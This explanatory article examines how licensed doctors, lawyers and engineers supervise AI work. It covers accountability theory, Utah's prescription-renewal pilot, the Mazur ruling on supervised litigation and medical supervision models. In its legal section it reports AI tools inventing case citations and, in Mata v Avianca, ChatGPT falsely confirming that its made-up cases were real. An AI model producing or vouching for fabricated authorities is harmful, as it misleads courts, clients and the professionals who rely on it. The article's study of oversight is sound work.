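# Human review of AI work in medicine, law and engineering, and how far supervision can replace accountability

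## What supervision, accountability and human review mean

In human review of AI work, a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, examines what an AI system has produced and approves, changes or rejects it. Medical trainees, paralegals and drafters have long done work they could not lawfully do alone, on the condition that a licensed person supervises them and answers for the result. Clinics, law firms and engineering firms now put AI systems in the same position. The delegate is the person or AI system that does the supervised work, and the reviewer is the licensed professional who examines it. People disagree about how much the reviewer's presence achieves, and they often misunderstand each other because they use "supervision", "accountability", "responsibility" and "liability" interchangeably.

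### One renewal, five notions

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks an online service for another 90 days' supply. An AI system checks her identity, reads the label in a photograph of her pill bottle, looks up the record of what pharmacies have dispensed to her, asks about side effects and new illnesses, and drafts a renewal. A doctor approves the draft and the pharmacy fills it. Utah has run a pilot of this kind with the company Doctronic since January 2026. But a blood test two months ago showed a sharp fall in the patient's kidney function. The kidneys clear lisinopril from the body, so her usual dose may now be too high. The test result is in her own doctor's files. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that dispensing records do not reliably include laboratory values.

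Supervision means directing, monitoring and reviewing a delegate's work, with the power to correct or stop it. That power is essential, because a doctor who can read a draft but cannot hold it back is only an observer.

Responsibility for a task means only having the job of doing it. Someone or something had the job of finding out about the patient's kidneys before the renewal went out, and the clinic could have given that job to the doctor, a nurse or the AI system's questionnaire. In this thin sense a machine can have responsibility for a task, much as a smoke alarm has the job of detecting smoke.

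Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. If the patient complains to the medical board, the doctor, not the questionnaire, has to explain why they approved the renewal without a recent blood test.

Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty for harm. It can depend on fault, as when a court finds that a doctor fell below the standard of the profession, but an employer commonly has to pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong.

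A licence to practise is permission from the state to do a kind of work. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that state and federal laws in the United States limit prescribing to licensed professionals. A doctor's approval therefore makes an AI's draft a lawful prescription, which the draft's accuracy alone cannot do.

In ordinary practice most of these fall on one person, which is probably why people treat them as the same thing. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article in which the line of responsibility for a doctor's wrong renewal is short, consisting of a named clinician, a licence, a board and a malpractice insurer. But one form of responsibility can apply without another. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023)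 describes discipline and negligence claims as parallel processes with different purposes. Discipline protects the public by deterring the professional or barring them from practice, while a negligence claim tries to return the injured person to the position they were in before. A board can therefore discipline a doctor for a reckless renewal that hurt nobody, even though a court would have no injury to compensate.

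Utah deliberately separated licensing enforcement from legal liability. Under the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division agrees not to take enforcement action against a clinician who only serves as the named prescriber for the AI system's renewals. An injured patient keeps every legal remedy, so the clinician could still end up in court over one of those renewals.

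### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

The definition of accountability above is slightly shortened from one by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens was writing about the European Union and was frustrated that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) therefore treats accountability as a specific social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A separate article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an official who behaves openly and fairly. A doctor can have the virtue without answering to any forum, or be evasive and still be subject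 to the mechanism.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still be very effective at getting redress.

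This dispute matters when the delegate is a machine. An AI system can explain on request why it drafted the renewal, and a medical board could question it further and judge the answers. If explanation and debate were enough, the system would already be close to accountable. But Bovens's definition also requires that it could face consequences, and it is unclear what a consequence for an AI system would be. Claudia Haupt, a law professor, doubted in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (2019) that discipline would work here, because the threat of sanctions may bring a human professional back to the standard but is unlikely to change how an AI system behaves. Developers can retrain or withdraw a system after a bad renewal, but then it is the developers who are responding to the forum, and any accountability is theirs.

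Keeping records does not amount to accountability either. In a passage headed "Transparency and Accountability", Doctronic's proposal to Utah commits the company to logging every decision point in the system and keeping the log open to review. Bovens counts transparency as only a precondition of accountability. A forum can examine the log, but someone still has to appear before the forum and defend what the log contains.

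Accountability is a relation, so calling someone "accountable" is incomplete without saying to whom. Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: political bodies, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and the wider public. A doctor who reviews AI drafts for a company may owe explanations to both a manager who wants speed and a medical board that wants care, and can satisfy one but not the other.

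Under the same definition, supervision can exist without accountability. Bovens treats control as the broader category, since one person can direct another's conduct with orders, money or rules without having to justify anything to a forum. For example, an engineer at the company that runs the renewal service supervises the system by watching its error reports and can switch it off. The engineer may have to explain things to a boss, but has no medical licence for a board to take away, and so supervises medical work without being accountable to the medical profession for it.

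Accountability without supervision is at least as common. Under what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the highest official answers to outsiders for everything done below. A government minister, for example, answers to parliament for a decision by a junior official whom the minister has never met. This gives the forum one person to question, which helps when so many people contributed to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. But when the forum comes to pass judgement, it seems unfair to punish someone for a thing they neither did nor knew about. Bovens thinks it morally far more adequate to judge each individual by their own contribution, and regards that approach as characteristic of the professions. A doctor's approval of an AI draft fits neither scheme neatly, because the doctor answers for the whole renewal, as a minister would, but a disciplinary tribunal will want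 to know what the doctor personally did.

### Why professions are licensed

These arrangements exist because clients cannot judge the quality of the advice they buy. Haupt puts the standard case that professionals have knowledge their clients lack and need for important decisions. The patient with the failing kidneys cannot tell a careful renewal from a careless one. Often she could not tell afterwards either, since many careless renewals do no harm and illness may follow a careful one. A doctor who approves renewals without reading them may therefore keep every patient. So the state tests competence before it lets anyone practise, and professional bodies and courts deal with failures later.

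The case for regulating a profession also depends on how much harm its members could do. Ignorance alone would not justify regulation, since most people also know little about how their washing machine works. NiFhaolain and colleagues report that most jurisdictions, when deciding whether to create a new statutory profession, consider whether its members' conduct could harm the public. Of the 229 regulated professions that a European Commission database lists for Ireland, they found 69 whose members must carry insurance against claims by people they injure. They could classify all 69 under health, safety or rights, though "rights" includes property rights and so covers auctioneers and letting agents. Critics of licensing object to its effects on the distribution of wealth, among other things, but Haupt finds that even they tend to accept it where the potential harm is serious.

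A client who cannot judge the advice also cannot judge how well it was supervised. A patient who is told that "a doctor reviewed this" cannot tell whether the doctor spent five minutes on it or two seconds. The reviewer is supposed to check the advice because the patient can't, but the patient has to take that check on trust too.

### Approving, monitoring and the timing of review

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for requiring a person to approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Engineers often contrast it with "human on the loop", where a person monitors the system and may intervene. NiFhaolain and colleagues warn that neither phrase has a legal definition, so a company that uses one has not promised anything specific.

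Approval and monitoring differ in practice when the person does nothing. Renewals that need a doctor's approval wait while the doctor is at lunch, but renewals the doctor only monitors still go out. An inattentive monitor therefore lets errors through from the start, while an inattentive approver causes delay, at least until they start clicking without reading.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening. To monitor well, people need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible in the time they have. The doctor in the example fails the first condition if the blood test never appears on the screen. The paper also distinguishes the overseer who corrects a single output from the developer who watches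 performance across many cases and retrains the system. It warns most strongly that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates an illusion of human control.

Approving work is also different from examining it. The Utah office observes that in conventional primary care, without AI, a covering clinician frequently approves refill requests from a queue with limited individual review of recent tests or changes in the patient's condition. It concedes that precise national data on the depth of such review are scarce. A clinician who works this way is still fully "in the loop". Their sign-off, the signature or approval by which a reviewer adopts work as their own, is legally complete whether or not they examined the request.

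Types of review therefore differ in their timing and in how many outputs the reviewer checks. Review before release means checking every output before it takes effect. Review after release means checking outputs that have already taken effect. Sampled review means checking only some outputs, chosen at random or by a rule such as "all blood thinners". Utah's agreement provides for each in turn as the pilot matures.

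An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 renewals, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer's detection rate (the share of the delegate's errors that the reviewer finds) is 70 per cent.

| Arrangement | Errors found, on average | Wrong renewals sent to the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 14 | 6 |
| Review after release | 14 | 20 |
| Random 5 per cent sample, after release | 0.7 | 20 |

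Review after release finds just as many errors, but the doctor then has to reach the patient before she takes the pills, or at least many of them. With random sampling, the share of all errors found is the share of outputs sampled multiplied by the detection rate, here 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5 per cent. The chance that the review finds none of the 20 errors is (1 − 0.035)^20, or about 49 per cent, so a clean report from such a sample is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

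Reviewing a sample of cases is a poor way to protect individual patients, but it takes little effort to estimate the system's error rate this way, provided that the sample is random and large enough. Choosing cases by a rule that picks out risky ones can find more errors per hour of the doctor's time, although the error rate among those cases does not describe the system as a whole.

### Two claims about substitution

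Supervision and accountability both cost money, so anyone who pays for both will wonder whether one could replace the other. Two claims that it could appear in discussions of AI in the professions, more often as assumptions than as stated positions.

The first substitution claim is that **if a professional supervises the work, the delegate need not be answerable for it**. On this view, nobody needs to be able to discipline the AI system that drafted the renewal, because a doctor who can lose a licence reviews the draft. Haupt comes close to this view in writing that the question of licensing the AI "remains secondary" while AI complements a human professional instead of replacing one. But Haupt adds that a properly licensed professional who does not understand the technology is not qualified to supervise it. The claim therefore holds only if the reviewer can find the delegate's errors. A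 licensed doctor who cannot see the patient's blood test, for example, could miss that the renewal is unsafe for the patient's kidneys.

The second substitution claim is that **a named accountable person makes close supervision unnecessary**. On this view, someone whose livelihood is at stake will work out how much checking is needed without anyone else prescribing it. NiFhaolain and colleagues propose something similar, a new statutory profession of "AI Architect" whose members would sign off certain AI systems, carry insurance and face discipline. Their proposal still includes some supervision, since the architect would also check the data and certify the model before deployment. Engineering regulators reject the idea that accountability alone is enough when they require "responsible charge", meaning that a licensed engineer must have control and knowledge of the work before sealing it.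 The claim holds only if the consequences are likely enough to change what the accountable person does, and if that person had the power to prevent the harm.

The two claims are especially risky together. A clinic could argue that its AI system need not answer to anyone because a doctor supervises it, and that the doctor need not look closely because the doctor is accountable. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but when the clinic relies on both, the patient gets a signed prescription renewal although nobody has checked her kidney function.

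## Legal practice: unlicensed work under a lawyer's supervision

In 2026 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales had to decide whether a person with no licence may do work that the law reserves to lawyers if a licensed lawyer supervises it and answers for it. This is close to the first substitution claim. The delegate was human and the dispute did not involve AI, but the judges had to explain what makes supervised work count as the supervisor's own. A law firm that gives work to an AI system depends on the same explanation.

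### A debt claim and a criminal offence

The dispute that led to the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), which lawyers usually call Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys, began when Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart refused to pay the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys more than £50,000 in fees. The firm hired Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors to recover the money. Peter Middleton of Goldsmith Bowers drafted the claim, filed it through the courts' online system and signed the particulars as "Head of Commercial Litigation". Mazur and Stuart, who were representing themselves, noticed that Middleton had no practising certificate, the licence a solicitor needs.

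Middleton had been suspended from practice as a solicitor since 2008. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which licenses and disciplines solicitors in England and Wales, later allowed the firm to employ Middleton on condition that a named solicitor supervised the work. From 2022 the supervisor was Robert Ashall, a director of the firm.

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities to people authorised by a regulator, with some exemptions. One is "the conduct of litigation", which covers starting court proceedings, prosecuting and defending them, and formal steps such as serving documents. Ordinary legal advice is not reserved. Under section 14, carrying on a reserved activity without being entitled to is an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. If the activity is the conduct of litigation, the person is also in contempt of court. A person has a defence if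 they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were committing the offence.

In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon held in the High Court that the firm's authorisation did not extend to its employees. He ruled that an unlicensed employee may support a solicitor who conducts litigation but may not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. Both the SRA and the Law Society, the solicitors' representative body, had asked for that distinction. Nine months earlier, the SRA had taken the opposite view and told Goldsmith Bowers that Middleton had done nothing wrong.

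For decades, many firms had been working in ways that Sheldon's ruling did not allow. Law centres, which are charities that give free legal help, could have one solicitor for up to five unlicensed caseworkers, each with their own clients. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives appealed. Its members often work under solicitors, and most have no litigation licence.

### Doing the work and carrying it on

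The Institute won on 31 March 2026. Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, held that "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and "carry on" refers to directing, controlling and taking responsibility for them. An unlicensed employee may therefore do any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf without committing an offence, as long as the solicitor keeps the responsibility, because the solicitor is then the one carrying on the litigation.

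Much of the reasoning is historical. In 1883 the House of Lords considered law stationers who took solicitors' papers to the probate registry, and held that the statutes required a real solicitor behind the work but that the solicitor did not have to go there in person. In Myers v Elman (1940), a solicitor who was away from the office for weeks at a time had left a lawsuit to an experienced clerk. The House of Lords made the solicitor pay the other side's costs personally, and Lord Atkin remarked that delegation was inevitable but did not let a solicitor evade a duty to the court. Birss concluded that Parliament must have known of such delegation in 2007 and had not meant to make it a crime.

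The other side had a serious argument from the text of the Act, which exempts people who do conveyancing or probate work under supervision but has no such exemption for litigation. If supervised litigation was lawful without an exemption, it is odd that the other activities needed one. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, thought this decisive and argued that "carry on" simply means "do". Birss replied that different considerations may apply to different reserved activities, and that courts had long read this offence narrowly because it carries criminal penalties.

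A concession by the SRA and the Law Society, however, damaged the High Court's distinction most. The Law Society first argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before an employee issues it, even if the deadline for suing is about to pass and nobody can reach the solicitor. The SRA then accepted that staff could issue simple debt claims under rigorous systems without the solicitor knowing about each one, and the Law Society adopted that position. But if a solicitor can conduct a claim without knowing about it, approval cannot be what makes the solicitor the person conducting it. The Institute's lawyers pointed out that only continuing responsibility could explain the result.

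### How much supervision the solicitor owes

Birss wrote that delegation requires "proper direction, management supervision and control" and left the details to the regulators. In some cases, a solicitor has to approve each step before the employee takes it. For routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample of the employee's work may be enough. Ashall and Middleton had spoken regularly about individual cases and met every month, and on that evidence Birss had no doubt that Ashall was the one carrying on the litigation.

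The responsibility that the solicitor keeps includes the professional duties listed in the Act: to act with independence and integrity, maintain proper standards of work, serve the client's best interests and meet the duty to the court. The Institute's own lawyers accepted that a solicitor would not keep this responsibility during a year's sabbatical, but would during a week's holiday.

Lady Justice Andrews agreed with Birss but cautioned that supervision on paper is not enough. The unlicensed person must be "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual"; otherwise, that person commits the offence.

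The law is less clear when supervision is real but poor. Miller and Nelson (2026), in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others*, quote the judgment as first issued, which allowed supervised litigation "provided the authorised individual puts in place appropriate arrangements". On that wording, staff might have committed a crime by working under a badly designed sampling scheme. The court later revised three paragraphs, and the duty to make proper arrangements is now in a separate sentence that begins "As a matter of regulation". The revised text is better read as making weak supervision a disciplinary matter, with the criminal offence beginning where the solicitor has given up direction and responsibility altogether.

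Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026), a barrister's commentary that quotes the earlier wording, warned that both the unlicensed person and the supervising solicitor commit an offence if the supervision is not proper. That goes further than Andrews, whose sentence concerns only the unlicensed person. Section 16 of the Act does create an offence for an employer whose employee breaks section 14, but the employer will often be the firm rather than the solicitor who was meant to supervise.

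On 12 June 2026, the SRA published its answer to the questions left to regulators. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, the guidance grew from nine pages to 24. Under the SRA's *Effective supervision*, solicitors can show direction by giving instructions on each matter or by setting up a standard process that requires staff to refer anything unusual to someone more senior. They should write down why they chose their arrangements, and check more of the work when an error would hurt the client badly, the work needs a lot of judgement or the delegate is inexperienced. A small sample may be enough for low-risk, standardised work, but it has to include work that the delegate did not ask the supervisor to look at.

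The SRA illustrates that last requirement with a fictional conveyancing firm. Six paralegals use a template to advise clients about their leases. The housing developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template because the paralegals do not realise they should also read the leases. The supervising partner looks at their work only when one of them brings her a tricky question. The mistake lasts more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. Supervisors who rely on delegates to raise problems will miss the ones the delegates have not noticed.

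Other examples give a rough idea of the minimum. A solicitor with their own caseload who looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months is not supervising them effectively. A firm that checks only a small sample of high-risk work because it has too many files to check more is also not supervising effectively, and the SRA tells such a firm to pay for more supervision. A solicitor three years into practice may supervise someone with 20 years' experience, provided the solicitor can exercise real control.

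The SRA also lists signs that an unlicensed person has taken over: making substantive decisions about the case, determining strategy, or dealing with the court as if the case were their own. The Court of Appeal was relaxed about Middleton having advised the client, taken instructions and hired a barrister. That is hard to reconcile with the SRA's list, so firms will probably find the SRA stricter than the judges.

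### An AI delegate under the Act

No English court appears to have decided whether the reasoning in Mazur covers AI systems, so the answer has to be inferred from the judgment. Section 14 applies to "a person", and AI has no separate legal personality, as the SRA noted in *Misuse of AI*, its warning to solicitors of 17 August 2026. An AI system therefore cannot commit the offence and needs no permission. The court's test depends on who directs, controls and takes responsibility for the task, whatever performs it. A solicitor who sets the system's instructions, checks its work and answers for the result is therefore the one carrying on the litigation.

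The permissive half of Mazur extends to AI quite easily, but Andrews's caution is harder to apply. If Ashall had only lent his name, Middleton would have risked up to two years in prison, which gives a human delegate a strong reason to insist on being supervised. If a solicitor lets an AI system file claims and never looks at them, the AI system commits no offence. Section 14 does not apply to the solicitor, who is entitled to conduct litigation, and the employer's offence in section 16 requires an employee who has broken section 14. On a plain reading, then, the criminal law against sham supervision of a paralegal does not cover a licensed solicitor's sham supervision of a machine, although the professional rules still do. A court might also decide that an unlicensed company running the system was the one carrying on the litigation. That question matters for AI-based firms such as Garfield,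 which pursues small debts with the SRA's authorisation.

Birss's remark about meetings and samples also needs care when applied to AI. The judges were describing a practice built on experienced clerks, and the House of Lords in 1883 had spoken of a "competent agent". The SRA likewise ties the amount of checking to the delegate's experience and competence. Whether lighter supervision is justified for an AI system depends on evidence about its errors, which Mazur doesn't provide. The SRA had suggested to the court that staff could issue debt claims by following detailed flow charts, with instructions on when to ask for help. Conventional software can follow a flow chart exactly, but a solicitor can be less sure that a language model has followed the instructions, because it generates text and may do so differently each time.

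The SRA's guidance does not settle when reviewing a sample is enough. Its section on AI has three sentences, in which the SRA tells firms to consider what effective supervision looks like, make sure that outputs receive appropriate human review, and keep an authorised individual ultimately responsible.

Middleton was also accountable himself, so Mazur does not show that supervision makes a delegate's own accountability unnecessary. The SRA had set conditions on his employment, the Act lets regulators make rules for the employees of licensed lawyers, and he was immune from prosecution only while the supervision was genuine. The court allowed an unlicensed delegate to do the work, but it did not have to consider a delegate that no regulator or court could hold accountable.

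### The American rules

In the United States, the American Bar Association drafts Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which take effect when a state adopts some version of them. A comment to Rule 5.5, much like Mazur, allows a lawyer to delegate work to paraprofessionals if the lawyer supervises it and retains responsibility for it. Rule 5.1 covers supervising other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers supervising everyone else.

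Both rules require partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to put firm-wide measures in place that give reasonable assurance of proper conduct. They also require a lawyer with direct authority over someone to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct meets the lawyer's own professional obligations. Under both rules, a supervisor is also responsible for a particular breach if they ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to avoid or limit the damage but took no reasonable action.

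The Model Rules are narrower than the English rule. Under the SRA's code, solicitors "remain accountable for the work carried out through them" and must also supervise it effectively. Under the Model Rules, a supervisor who made reasonable efforts and knew nothing of the misconduct has no disciplinary responsibility for it, although the client may still be able to sue the firm. The difference could matter a lot with AI. An American supervisor can defend themselves by showing that the firm had a sensible policy, trained its staff and checked a reasonable amount of the work. An English supervisor can use the same evidence to show that they supervised effectively, but they are still accountable for the work.

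In 2012 the Association changed the title of Rule 5.3 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", and its comments now cover outside services such as document-management companies. This makes the rule easier to apply to an AI vendor, though the text still refers to a nonlawyer's conduct, which fits software awkwardly. The Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), its main ethics opinion on generative AI, mostly avoids this problem by focusing on people. Under the opinion, managers must set clear policies on allowed uses, and supervisors must make sure that lawyers and staff follow them and are trained in the tools.

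*Formal Opinion 512* ties the amount of review to the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of long contracts does not necessarily have to read every one if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. This is sampled review with the sample taken in advance, so it works only if the new contracts resemble the tested ones. An unfamiliar kind of clause could defeat it, as the new lease defeated the SRA's fictional paralegals.

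### False citations and who answered for them

Invented case citations are the best-documented failure of supervised AI work in law. They are easier to check for than omissions, so judges and opponents keep finding them, and the published decisions usually record who did what. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court filings, which passed 500 entries in November 2025 and has grown since. Many entries concern people without a lawyer, and the database can only include errors that somebody caught and a judge wrote about, so the total doesn't measure how often lawyers make this mistake. The SRA received only 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, including breaches of confidentiality, according to New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*.

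The problem became widely known through Mata v Avianca, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing the airline over an injured knee, used ChatGPT for research and drafted a filing that relied on cases that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cases. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a joint $5,000. A lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it, and LoDuca was at fault because he had made none. The judge indicated that the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had promptly admitted what had happened.

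The leading English case is Ayinde v Haringey, which two senior judges decided in June 2025. A barrister, a lawyer who specialises in advocacy, had cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. A solicitor at a law centre had instructed her, and an earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, but the two senior judges did not accept her explanation. They thought her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and partly because those who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work might themselves have failed. They still referred both her and the solicitor to their regulators.

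The judges heard a second case alongside Ayinde, in which a solicitor had filed a document with 18 invented cases among its 45 citations. The solicitor had relied on legal research by the client, who was not a lawyer. The judges referred this solicitor to the SRA as well.

The immigration judges of the Upper Tribunal held in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), decided in November 2025, that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through "is likely to be more culpable" than a lawyer who fails to check their own. In one of the two cases before the tribunal, the senior solicitor had signed a claim form for a student, Fiza Munir. The attached grounds cited several authorities that the judge could not find and misdescribed a decision that the same judge had written. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that the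 solicitor blamed a part-time trainee, who had used an old precedent and practitioners' blogs. The solicitor asked the tribunal not to refer him to the SRA, but the Law Gazette reported that it did, because of the false citations and his failure to supervise the work of others.

A supervisor could be more at fault than a lawyer who fails to check their own draft, because the supervisor has the separate job of catching what a less experienced person is likely to get wrong. The firm may also have let that person do the work only because the supervisor was there. In this case the supervisor was also the firm's compliance officer.

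In the High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), from May 2026, Judge Mullen criticised lawyers at every level, from junior to partner. An insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and the international law firm Pinsent Masons made a routine application for the court to transfer his cases to someone else and release him from liability. The judge asked what power the court had to grant the release. The firm replied by quoting a paragraph of the Insolvency Rules that appeared to provide that power. The judge looked the paragraph up and found that it dealt with something else, and that the quoted words appeared nowhere in the rules. The firm then explained that the passage was a "summary conclusion" and not a quotation, although its letter had introduced it with "provides as follows".

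A junior solicitor used AI to research a legal point, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026). The Law Gazette reports that AI also produced the letter of explanation. The judge found that the junior had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process", and that a more senior solicitor and a partner had failed to supervise properly. He intended the judgment as a public admonishment of the firm and its senior lawyers, and named the two supervisors but not the junior. The firm referred itself to the SRA, and all three solicitors face enquiries, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents’ botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* (2026).

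Two of these cases got worse because someone used AI to deal with doubts about AI. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, and it replied that they were. The Upper Tribunal ran a similar test on Horleston, a fictitious case from the other matter before it. When the judges asked Google's AI slightly different questions, it listed different panels of judges who had supposedly decided the case. A reviewer who checks a draft with the system that wrote it, or with one that makes the same kind of mistake, may become more confident without finding the error.

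In these decisions, supervision never shifted all the blame to the supervisor. The drafter who used ChatGPT in New York was sanctioned alongside the colleague who signed, and the Pinsent Masons junior faces the regulator with the two supervisors. Junior lawyers have their own professional duties, so they could be held to account too. An AI system has no such duties, so when it does the work, there is no one below the supervisor to hold to account. Under the SRA's warning notice, relying on AI output would not be a defence, and supervisors may be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review.

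The deterrent effect of these penalties is doubtful. The Upper Tribunal saw "a considerable increase" in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, even though, as it noted, Ayinde had been widely publicised. More lawyers were probably using AI by then, so the warnings may have prevented some errors without stopping the rise. Still, according to the second substitution claim, people whose careers are at stake will work out for themselves how much to check, and many plainly had not.

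The tribunal responded by changing its claim form for judicial review, which now requires the legal representative to confirm, in a signed statement of truth, that every authority exists, that a reader can find it from the citation, and that it supports the point the lawyer cites it for. A lawyer whose signed statement is wrong should ordinarily expect a referral to their regulator. A lawyer can check that a case exists in about a minute on a free website, but has to read it to know whether it supports the argument.

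## Medicine: review before, after and by sample

In Mazur, the Court of Appeal left regulators to decide how closely a solicitor must watch a delegate. Medicine has more detailed answers, because teaching hospitals rely on doctors who may not yet practise alone. American training rules distinguish between a supervisor who is in the room, one who is on call, and one who reviews the case afterwards. Utah's prescription pilot is meant to take an AI system through similar steps.

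### Trainees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants

New medical graduates in the United States train for at least three years as residents, under senior doctors called attendings. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education defines three levels of supervision for residents. Under direct supervision, the supervisor is with the resident for the key parts of the patient encounter or follows it live by video or audio. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is elsewhere but immediately available to give guidance or step in. Under oversight, the supervisor reviews the case and gives feedback after the resident has provided care.

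First-year residents start under direct supervision. After that, the programme decides how closely each resident must be supervised for each kind of work. A resident may treat pneumonia with an attending on call but need one at the bedside for a difficult procedure. Indirect supervision relies on residents to notice when a case is beyond them. Supervision by the SRA's fictional partner had the same weakness, because she only looked at the questions her paralegals brought her.

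Nurse practitioners (nurses with graduate clinical training) and physician assistants (who take a shorter medical course than doctors) also diagnose and prescribe. More than half of US states let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision, while others require a written agreement with a doctor. Physician assistants more often need such an agreement. Some states also require review of a sample of charts. Missouri, for example, has required the collaborating doctor to review at least 10 per cent of a nurse practitioner's charts every two weeks, and 20 per cent of those in which the nurse prescribed controlled drugs. But *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) found no standard protocol for how a doctor should supervise, even where the doctor keeps ultimate responsibility.

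In this system, people who work with less supervision are also more personally accountable. A nursing board can revoke the licence of a nurse practitioner who practises alone, and an injured patient can sue the practitioner by name. Residents risk less, but their programme can still hold them back or dismiss them.

England has recently moved towards tighter control of physician associates, who usually have a science degree and two years of further training. They work under a doctor and cannot prescribe. The National Health Service had taken them on without national agreement about what they could safely do. In 2022 Emily Chesterton, who was 30, died of a blood clot in her lungs after an associate at a London general practice had seen her twice without recognising it. She had not realised that the associate was not a doctor.

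The government asked Gillian Leng, the president of the Royal Society of Medicine, to review the role. The Leng review, published in July 2025, found too little research to settle whether the role was safe. It recommended keeping the role but changing it. Associates should be called "physician assistants", have a named doctor as supervisor, and spend at least two years in hospitals before working in general practice. Supervising doctors should get training and time to supervise. Most importantly, assistants should not see undifferentiated patients, those nobody has diagnosed yet, except under national protocols.

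That last restriction makes sense because whoever sees the patient first decides which symptoms to ask about and write down. A supervisor who reads the notes can correct a doubtful diagnosis but may never learn about a symptom the assistant didn't ask about.

### A randomised trial of closer supervision

In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (2018), Kathleen Finn and colleagues tested whether closer supervision prevents errors. The nine-month trial took place on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital, where residents go on rounds each day to plan their patients' care. In one arm, an attending physician joined these rounds for patients who were already on the ward. In the other, the attending stayed away but was available. Each of the 22 attendings worked in both arms, in random order, so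 differences between attendings could not easily distort the comparison.

The trial covered 1,259 patients. The researchers counted 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days under the usual arrangement and 91.1 when the attending joined the rounds. That is 15 per cent fewer, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.21). The trial did not show that closer supervision reduces errors, and it was too small to rule out a useful benefit. It also compared two amounts of supervision, so its results don't show what would happen with none.

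The extra supervision left residents feeling less autonomous, and first-year residents spoke less, averaging 55 minutes per round with an attending present and 64 without. The attendings, however, rated the quality of care higher when they had joined in. They may have been right, but the error counts do not confirm it, and reviewers asked whether their own reviewing works will probably give a similarly favourable answer.

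### A diagnostic AI that may not give advice

Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, designed a way for doctors to supervise a diagnostic AI, drawing on how nurse practitioners and physician assistants are supervised. Their system, g-AMIE, interviews the patient by text. A doctor reviews the case later, at a convenient time, and must approve any diagnosis before the patient receives it. The design includes no plan to relax this requirement.

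During the interview, g-AMIE may not give "individualized medical advice", which includes telling patients what is wrong with them or recommending a treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change for their case. One part of the system takes a history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to choose between them, then summarises the patient's answers so that the patient can correct them. A second part checks each reply for advice before the patient sees it.

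The system then writes the case as a SOAP note, a standard medical format that separates what the patient reports (subjective), what someone has measured (objective), the diagnosis (assessment) and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees the note and the message next to the full transcript of the conversation, and can edit everything except the transcript. The doctor then sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

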